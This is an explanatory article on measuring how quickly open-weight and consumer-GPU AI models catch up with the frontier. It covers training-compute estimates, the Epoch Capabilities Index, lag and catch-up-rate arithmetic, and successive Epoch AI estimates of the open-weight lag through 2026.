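# How long frontier AI capabilities stay out of reach of models trained with far less compute

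## How a lag and a compute ratio are measured

A frontier AI model is one that has the best score of any model released by a given date. Other models usually reach the same score within months, and some of them take far less computation to train. Measuring how many months this takes, and how much less computation, helps estimate how soon a small company, or someone with a single graphics card, could obtain an ability that only a few companies can afford to build.

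The *lag* is the time between the release of a frontier model and the release of the first model of a chosen kind that matches it. That kind might be small models, models trained with little compute, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download (a closed model is available only as a service). Every study also needs a *matching rule*, a rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. The simplest is an equal or higher score on one test. Studies use release dates because companies seldom publish when they finished training.

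### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a short formula usually gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses on each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the model processes the token. The other 4 are in the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 4 from two calculations of equal size, one for the layer's own parameters and one that the preceding layer needs.

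The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a widely used database of training compute, and the rule in its documentation page *Estimation* is to count only the active experts. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) reported that its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an overestimate by a factor of about 18.

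The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage on general text. Pre-training took nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours, 2.664 million of 2.788 million, while post-training took about 5,000. But DeepSeek also used one of its R1 reasoning models to improve V3 through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The 3.3 × 10^24 figure doesn't include the compute used to create R1.

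Most frontier companies publish neither N nor D. For their models, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and a utilisation rate, typically 30 to 50%. If the hardware is also unknown, it may infer compute from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns in its documentation against using these benchmark-based estimates in any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute, since the argument would be circular.

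Epoch AI also labels its compute estimates by confidence, using 90% intervals: "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" a factor of 10, and "Speculative" a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is Speculative. A ratio of two estimates is affected by the errors in both. If those errors are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, the ratio of two Confident estimates is accurate to within a factor of about 5, and the ratio of GPT-4's compute to a Confident estimate only to within a factor of about 37. A model reported to match GPT-4's score with a hundredth of the compute could therefore have used anywhere from about 3 to 3,700 times less.

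### From benchmarks to an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It separates models only when their scores fall in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. A benchmark saturates when the best models all score near the maximum, so it can no longer rank them. Most recent benchmarks saturate within one or two years, which leaves little time to watch a model trained with less compute catch up. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into one index.

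The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares AI models that took different benchmarks, using a statistical model from educational testing that compares pupils who sat different exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s, each AI model has an ability A, and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d))). An AI model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and about 13 on one with a slope of 0.21. The fit estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores on 41 benchmarks. AI models that took several benchmarks make it possible to put them all on a common scale. An AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch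 AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so a researcher can compare ECI with both without circularity.

Using the ECI means assuming that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Two models with the same ECI may therefore differ greatly on a particular ability.

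The company Artificial Analysis uses a simpler measure, its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores from tests that the company mostly runs itself. Version 5.0.1, of November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science, general), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The tests change often. Version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped three older ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50 even though no model had got worse, as the news site The Decoder reported. A score on this index therefore means little without its version number, and a catch-up study has to take both models' scores from the same version.

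### Lag, compute ratio and catch-up rate

"Catch-up" can refer to any of three quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them. The lag is a number of months. The *compute ratio*, R, is the frontier model's training compute divided by that of the model that matches it. The *catch-up rate* is the factor by which the least training compute needed for a fixed score falls in a year. If a later model reaches the score after t months with R times less compute, then

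rate = R^(12/t)

and the halving time, in months, is

12 ln 2 / ln(rate).

Suppose a model reaches the frontier model's score six months later with a quarter of the compute. Then R is 4, t is 6, and the rate is 4², or 16-fold a year. The halving time is 3 months, because the compute needed for that score halved twice in six months.

The table converts several rates. Some published estimates run from 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

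| Catch-up rate per year | Halving time | Time until 10 times less compute is enough | Time until 100 times less is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 7 months | 13 months |

Because the compute ratio is raised to the power 12/t, an error in the ratio affects the estimated rate more when the gap is short. If the ratio in the toy example is uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, it lies between 1.3 and 12. With a gap of six months, the rate could be anywhere from 1.8-fold to 144-fold a year. With a gap of two years, the range is 1.2-fold to 3.5-fold a year.

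One remedy is to use more than two models. Researchers fix a score and identify the *least-compute frontier*, the series of models that each reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. They plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a line, whose slope gives the catch-up rate. The improvement is limited because each line is often fitted to only a handful of models. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates mentions a result of 30,000-fold a year from this method and treats it as an obvious outlier.

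A lag between open-weight and closed models, such as Epoch AI's result of about four months on ECI, can't be converted into a compute ratio unless the training compute of both models is known. Suppose a closed model is trained with 10^25 FLOP and an open-weight model matches it four months later. If the open-weight model also took 10^25 FLOP, the compute ratio is 1, and reaching the same capability took no less compute the second time. If it took 10^24, the ratio is 10, which implies that the compute needed falls 1,000-fold a year. The ratio is hard to calculate in practice because compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, as Epoch AI's staff noted in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

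### Looking backward and looking forward

There are two ways to measure how far followers are behind the frontier. The backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier first reached the level of today's best follower. If it is now October and the best open-weight model matches a score the frontier first reached in June, the lag is four months. The forward-looking lag is the time it will take a follower to match today's frontier model. Policymakers usually want the forward-looking lag, since it measures how much time is left.

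Only the first can be measured today, because the event that would end the second has not happened. The two agree as long as leaders and followers improve at the same pace. Otherwise they part. Say the frontier gains 15 index points a year, followers gain 10, and the gap today is 5 points. The frontier stood at the followers' present level 5/15 of a year ago, so the backward-looking lag is four months. The followers need 5/10 of a year to reach the frontier's present level, so the forward-looking lag is six. (If followers are the faster group, the error runs the other way.)

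Forward-looking lags can be measured for older frontier models that a follower has since matched. Averaging these lags gives too low a figure, because recent models enter the sample only if a follower matched them quickly, and models not yet matched are left out.

### Catch-up and progress at the frontier

The term "algorithmic progress" is used for both catch-up and progress at the frontier, which may happen at different speeds. Catch-up is progress towards a score that some model has already reached, while progress at the frontier is how much further better methods and data would take the leading models on a given compute budget.

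Unlike leaders, followers already know that a capability is achievable, and they can read whatever the leader published and train on the outputs of stronger models. The essay in Gradient Updates cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. But some improvements help mainly at large scale, so a follower with little compute gains less from them than a leader does. In an experiment reported in the same essay, the transformer, the design behind current language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over an older design at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

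Ho and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better methods. They expressed a model's ability as k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much ability rises per unit of ln F, and b represents the quality of methods and data. They estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Among the models with the highest b at each date, the factor was about 9.

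They deliberately left out distilled models, which makes sense for their question but excludes one of the main ways followers catch up. The figures are also very uncertain, with ranges of 1 to 50 and 3 to 40. They depend heavily on k, which is estimated from twelve models, and using the Llama 3.1 family alone would put the first figure at about 20. The essay in Gradient Updates, which draws on this and other work, gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year for progress in methods and data, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

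Several laws use a fixed threshold of training compute to decide which models get extra scrutiny. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in US state laws. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the lower threshold, and the first model in Epoch AI's data above the higher one was Grok-3, in February 2025. These thresholds stay the same while the compute needed for a given ability falls. At a catch-up rate of 10-fold a year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 a year later and 10^24, which is below both thresholds, the year after. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, is also below both, and DeepSeek described its performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

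## Open-weight models against the closed frontier on Epoch's index

Epoch AI has estimated several times since 2024 how far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier. Open-weight models matter because their developers can't refuse requests or withdraw the model once other people have copies, as a company running a closed model as a service can. The lag is therefore roughly how long a new capability stays under some company's terms of use.

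Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier fell from about a year in 2024 to three months in October 2025, then rose to four months in May 2026. Six to seven months is probably a better reading of the May data, because Epoch AI's rule for deciding that an open-weight model has caught up is lenient.

### The estimates of 2024 and early 2025

Epoch AI's 2024 report compared models on individual benchmarks, since the ECI did not exist yet, and found that open models lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open models matched closed ones about a year late. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

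In a shorter analysis, last updated in February 2025, Epoch AI measured the gap in scores. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, led the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4. The lead was 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, which tests hard science questions, and 29 points on MATH Level 5, which tests competition math problems.

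Leads of that size can shrink quickly. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, about five weeks after o1. On Epoch AI's later ECI scores, o1 scores 11.6 points above Phi-4 but only 3.0 above R1.

### October 2025: three months

In October 2025 Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the lag again, this time with the ECI and for the whole period since January 2023. Emberson plotted the best closed and open-weight scores to date as two lines and measured the horizontal distance between them at each ECI value. Epoch AI put the average at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and gave it as "3 months" in the headline. The average vertical distance was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

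The first study's lag of a year and the second's of three months can both be right, even though the second also covers the period of the first, because the lag depends on which model it is measured from. Llama 3.1 405B came out 16 months after GPT-4, but the frontier had barely moved in the meantime, from an ECI of 126 in March 2023 to 130 in June 2024. Epoch AI rated Llama on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, which was only a month old. The lag was therefore 16 months measured forward from GPT-4 but about one month measured backward from Llama.

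The average also hides large variation in the lag. The October study counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, four times the average. The frontier gained less than 3 ECI points between March 2023 and May 2024, and because the study weights every point equally, that slow stretch has little influence on the average even though it takes up nearly half of the period. Averaging over days would have given it much more weight.

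Missing scores affected the October figures too. Epoch AI warned that the gap at that moment probably looked larger than it was, because some recent open-weight models had too few benchmark results for an ECI. This turned out to be correct. In the October data GPT-5 was 10.4 points ahead of the best open-weight model with a score, DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025. The scores of September 2026, which cover more models from that autumn, put the gap at the end of October 2025 at 5.3 points, between GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. (Some of the change comes from refitting the index, which shifts old scores a little each time.)

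### May 2026: four months, or six

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson updated the estimate on 29 May 2026, using the period from 1 January to 28 May. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The calculation relies on bootstrapping, a standard way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. For each day in the period, find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by then.
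2. Draw a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real set, with replacement, so that some scores appear twice and others drop out. Refit the whole index to the new set, and repeat this many times.
3. In each resample, compare the open-weight model's ECI with that of every past frontier model.
4. Count a past frontier model as matched if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of the resamples.
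5. Find the most recent date on which the frontier model was one that the open-weight model matches, and count the days since then.
6. Average these counts over all the days.

The comparison in step 3 is paired, meaning that both scores come from the same resample. This matters because a new draw of benchmarks can move the whole scale up or down. In the May data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has an ECI of 151.6 (interval 148 to 159), and GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 (interval 156 to 167). The intervals overlap, but much of their width probably comes from shifts that affect both models, which pairing removes.

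Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model at the end of the period. The frontier had passed its score on 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). By the point estimates alone, open-weight models were 191 days, or 6.3 months, behind the frontier on 28 May 2026.

Now suppose that Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro and the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), each in at least 5% of resamples, but beat the leader after that, GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), in fewer than 5%. The lag would then be 3.7 months, counted from GPT-5.3 Codex's release on 5 February 2026, although the models and their scores are the same in both calculations.

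Epoch AI reports that the average lag is six months instead of four if the open-weight model's point estimate must be strictly higher than the closed model's. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the two-month difference corresponds to about 2.3 points, so the 5% rule in effect lets an open-weight model count as matching a closed one while scoring that much lower. A stricter rule, requiring the open-weight model to win in at least 95% of resamples, would give a lag of about eight months if the errors are symmetrical.

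Epoch AI's rule is reasonable for its stated purpose of finding when an open-weight model has "plausibly caught up", but failing to show that two models differ does not show that they are equal. The rule also shortens the measured lag for open-weight models with few benchmark results, because their ECI is less certain and they therefore beat old leaders by chance in more of the resamples. Comparing point estimates avoids this problem, which makes six months the better central figure.

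The gap in points suggests the same lag or a slightly longer one. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, which puts the frontier's pace at 14 points a year. At that pace, a gap of 8 points corresponds to 6.9 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to 6 to 9.4 months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

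Between May and September, Kimi K2.6's score on the refitted index also fell slightly, to 151.0, while GPT-5.5 Pro's rose to 161.7. Averaging over the same days with the September scores gives a gap of about 9 points, which is still within Epoch AI's interval but corresponds to nearly eight months at the same pace.

A comparison by country also gives a longer lag. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed US ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, but the open-weight and Chinese groups overlap only partly. Meta's Llama models, which are American, led the open-weight field for part of the period, and some of the strongest Chinese models are closed.

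### Points and months

A given gap in ability corresponds to a shorter lag when the frontier is moving faster. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year. At that pace, an 8-point gap is a lag of 16 months, but at 14 points a year it is 7 months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%, which is less than the increase from 6 to 14 points a year but in the same direction. Part of the drop in the lag since 2024, when it was one year, may therefore come from faster progress at the frontier rather than from open-weight models getting closer to it in ability.

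The table shows the best open-weight model at several dates. The lags are calculated from Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, using point estimates only. Because the frontier moves in jumps, an open-weight model's score usually falls between those of two successive leaders, so its lag can reasonably be measured from either of two dates. The first is the release of the strongest former leader that the open-weight model equals or beats. The second is the later date when the frontier passed the open-weight model's score.

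| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | Points behind the leader | Months since the strongest leader it equals | Months since the frontier passed its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 (GPT-4o) | 1.1 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 (o1-mini) | 1.1 (o1) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 8.0 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7.5 (o3) |
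| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 7.6 (o3-pro) | 5.7 (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 (GPT-5 Pro) | 5.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 8.3 (GPT-5 Pro) | 6.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

These lags are measured on the day of release, when they are shortest. They grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

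Open-weight models were closest to the frontier in the middle of 2024. The gap in points then widened almost steadily for two years, until Kimi K3 halved it in a month. The estimated pace of open-weight progress depends heavily on this one model. From DeepSeek-R1 to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight score rose by about 9 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. Extending the period by one month to include Kimi K3 raises the open-weight rate to 12.

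This makes any forecast of the forward-looking lag unreliable. In mid-June, GLM-5.2 was 10.5 points behind Claude Fable 5, the leader since 9 June. At 9 points a year, open-weight models would have needed about 14 months to reach Fable 5's level, and at 14 points a year, nine months. Four weeks later, Kimi K3 had covered half the distance. Some of that jump could be noise, since the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, but even the bottom of that interval is above the top of GLM-5.2's.

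### Models that companies do not release

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its May figure may understate the gap. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Second, an ECI requires public benchmark scores, and the leading closed companies do not always release their most capable models, possibly for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The May data list one such system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased and without an ECI.

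Leaving out unreleased models doesn't matter for estimating when an ability that people can now rent will become free to download, but it is a flaw when estimating how far the leading companies are ahead of everyone else. At 14 points a year, an unreleased model 5 points above the best released one would add about four months to the lag.

Ordinary delays between finishing a model and releasing it matter less, because open-weight developers have them too. If a closed company takes five months to release a model and an open-weight developer takes two, release dates understate the lag in development by three months.

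### The same models on another index

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) repeated the measurement on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, using scores from 17 June. The method is simpler than Epoch AI's and makes no allowance for noise. It takes the 23 of 324 open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model, and matches each to the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag ranges from 2.2 months, between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, but Claude Fable 5 scored well above both, at 60 against GLM-5.2's 51.

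Under the same strict rule, the ECI gives very different lags from the other index for the same models, even though the other index's lags appear to confirm Epoch AI's four-month figure. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 is 4.5 points below GPT-5.4, and its lag is 6.9 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is 8.5 months on the ECI and 2.2 months on the other index. For DeepSeek V3, the ECI gives the shorter lag, 3.4 months compared with 9.8.

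Early figures from the Artificial Analysis index are less reliable than later ones. Version 4.1 uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, so 2023 models all score low and their order is partly chance, as yaroslavvb points out. Solar Mini, a small early model, scored above much stronger open-weight models, so yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

That doesn't explain the short lags of 2026. A likelier reason is that they were measured on only nine tests, compared with the 41 benchmarks behind the ECI, so doing well on a few of the nine can raise a model's score considerably. Averages also hide weaknesses. The three leading open-weight models of April 2026 had closed much of the gap on the overall index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) still found a wide gap on the hardest reasoning and agentic coding tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the three scored 34 to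 36%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts DeepSeek V3 7.5 months behind GPT-4o. It averages four benchmark scores, rescaled so that the best result of each era is 100. DeepSeek V3 scores 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as a match. DeepSeek V3's lag is therefore 3.4, 7.5 or 9.8 months, depending on the tests and how they are combined. That spread is wider than the one between Epoch AI's lenient and strict rules.

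### The gap since May 2026

Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026 provide a more recent estimate of the gap than Epoch's own. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model with 157.3, ahead of DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro (155.2) and GLM-5.2 (152.0). Claude Fable 5 still led overall with 162.5, 5.2 points above Kimi K3. The frontier had passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro, so the strict backward-looking lag was 5.9 months.

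The two numbers seem inconsistent, since 5.2 points is only 4.4 months of progress at the usual pace. They differ because no closed model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5 since June. When the frontier pauses, the gap in points can shrink while the lag in months keeps growing.

The September scores do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 165.3 at the start of September. A new leader with that score would be 8 points above Kimi K3, the same as the average gap in the May study.

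*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that in July Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*, from September, Kimi K3 has 44 and GPT-6 Astra has 53. Kimi K3's score fell because the index changed, so the 3-point lead in July and the 9-point lead in September aren't on the same scale. But even at its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 46, above Kimi K3 at its highest, and cost less than half as much per task ($0.82 against $2.00).

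Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its work on the subject, lists two narrow estimates of the lag published between May and the end of October 2026, but no new general estimate. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Both estimates are closer to the strict reading of the May study than to its headline figure.

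## Small models that run on one consumer graphics card

Few people could run one of the leading open-weight models at home. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which Epoch AI lists at a trillion parameters, would fill the memory of about 16 top gaming cards even at half a byte per parameter. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single card lag behind the frontier by 6 to 12 months, depending on the measure.

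Direct comparisons of models in the same data give similar lags, mostly seven to ten months, but small models are much weaker on factual knowledge. A small model can also take a lot of compute to train. One of the best 2025 models that run on a gaming card took slightly more training compute than PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022.

### What fits on a card

A graphics card has to hold three things in memory while it runs a model:

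memory = weights + key-value cache + overhead

The weights are the model's parameters. Somala and Emberson assumed 4-bit quantization, which means storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16, at an average cost of 0.54 bytes. The key-value cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. They allowed 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, and another 2 GiB for software overhead. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

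Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, or 22.4 GiB. Subtracting 8.6 GiB leaves 13.8 GiB for weights, enough for about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090 has 32 GB and cost under $2,500, and the same calculation gives roughly 40 billion. The study used limits of 28 billion and 40 billion. These limits apply to total rather than active parameters, which disadvantages mixture-of-experts models because all their experts have to be in memory.

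### The lag on four measures

Somala and Emberson looked for the best open models under these limits on public leaderboards, then compared them with the frontier on four measures:

- GPQA Diamond, the test of hard science questions.
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
- The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.
- LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The votes produce an Elo rating like those in chess.

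The lag on each measure is the average distance, in months, between two straight lines, one fitted to the record scores of small models and the other to those of frontier models. Fitting curves suited to percentage scores instead gave much the same results.

The table adds two direct comparisons, calculated from the scores Epoch AI published with the study. Each uses the best small model on that measure in August 2025 and counts the time up to that model's release date.

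| Measure | Average lag between the lines, months | Best small model (score) | Months since the strongest leader it equals | Months since the frontier passed its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (74) | 10.1 (o1-mini) | 7.3 (o1) |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (82) | 8.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 7.3 (o1) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 (53) | 7.8 (o1) | 5.9 (o3-mini) |
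| LMArena | 12.4 | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 (1,382) | 9.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024) | 7.8 (o1) |

The upper end of "6 to 12 months" comes only from LMArena, probably because of the early models. Until June 2024 every small model in the data was rated below GPT-4, the lowest-rated frontier model, so the lags for those small models can only be estimated by extending the frontier trend line back to before its data begin. Small models' ratings also rose faster than frontier models' ratings, by 125 points a year compared with 80, so an average over the whole period overstates the lag at its end. The direct comparisons give a lag on LMArena close to those on the other three measures.

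That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Artificial Analysis index already included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be "somewhat longer".

### Longer texts and older cards

The study's allowance for the cache is too small for some reasoning models, which can average 20,000 tokens of output. By Epoch AI's estimate, the cache then grows to 15 GiB. This would cut the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters and rule out both of the small models in the table. On the Artificial Analysis index the best remaining model would be OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, with 49 instead of 53, and the lag behind the frontier would be eight months instead of six. (Some techniques shrink the cache, so this is a pessimistic case.)

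Someone who kept an RTX 4090 would face the same two-month delay, because the best models of mid-2025 were too big for it. Part of small models' apparent progress therefore came from the extra memory on Nvidia's new card. People can also run larger models by compressing them further or moving part of the model off the card, with some loss of quality or speed. Epoch AI expects that doing so would shorten the lag modestly.

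### Small models in 2026

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded from the study that any frontier capability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". Results from 2026 support this for overall scores, but not for every kind of ability.

*Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026), published eight months after GPT-5's release, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at its low setting. Both small models can run on a MacBook after quantization. The title is slightly overstated because neither comparison is with GPT-5 at its highest setting, and the lag behind that setting was probably longer. The leading closed models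 at the time scored 57.

Models with equal overall scores can also have very different strengths. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 (medium) by 55 to 46 on Artificial Analysis' index of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. But on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and of avoiding made-up answers, it scored −42 against GPT-5's −10. A model from the same family with 397 billion parameters scored −30. Artificial Analysis attributes the weakness to size, since models with more parameters recall more facts, and doesn't expect longer reasoning alone to make up for it.

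The same weakness was already visible in 2024. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini trailed GPT-3.5 by only 2.6 points on MMLU, but by 22 points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Microsoft chose this trade-off by filtering facts such as the results of individual football matches out of the training data, to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning. A capability that depends on many obscure facts may therefore take longer than a year to reach a gaming card, unless the user can supply the facts another way, such as through a web search.

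*Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.0% of an easier set, TBLite, on the first attempt, but 21.6% of the harder TB2.1. Tmax-9B fell from 55.1% to 31.5%. All the models did worse on the harder set, but the small models' scores fell the most, so a lag measured on the easier tasks would probably be too short for the harder ones.

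### Why a small model can take a lot of compute to train

Training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so halving N and doubling D saves no compute. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that the best way to use a larger compute budget is to increase N and D in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

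*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest training loss (the error in predicting text) from a fixed amount of training compute. The ratio doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Smaller models take less compute to run and fit on more devices, so developers often train them on far more tokens than this ratio implies.

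The price of doing so follows from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The second and third terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters (N) and too little data (D). When N shrinks, the second term grows, so D has to rise until the third term has fallen by the same amount to keep the total loss unchanged.

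As an illustration, assume that the scaling-law exponents for model size and training tokens are both 0.3, and that the larger model's compute budget was divided optimally between the two. With the same methods and data quality, a model half the size needs 2.4 times as many tokens and 1.2 times the compute to reach the same loss. A model a quarter of the size needs 11 times the tokens and 2.8 times the compute, and a model less than about a tenth of the size can't reach that loss with any amount of data. When a small model matches a much larger one with less compute, the saving therefore has to come from better methods, better data or a poorly divided budget in the larger model.

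According to Epoch AI, the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models use around 400, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. EXAONE 4.0 32B, the LG AI Research model that leads two rows of the table above, is typical. Epoch AI lists it at 14 trillion training tokens, or 438 per parameter, and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 21 times as many total parameters but took only about a quarter more compute to train.

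People who can run such a model at home could not practically train one on the same card. A card sustaining 10^14 operations a second would take about 860 years to do EXAONE's training. The consumer-card lag therefore measures how soon people can use a capability after someone else has paid for the training.

### PaLM and Phi-3-mini

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) compares the smallest models to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 and 2024. In 2022 it was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and in 2024 it was Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction. Both models are long out of date and MMLU no longer separates the best models, but people still cite the 142-fold figure as a measure of how quickly AI gets cheaper.

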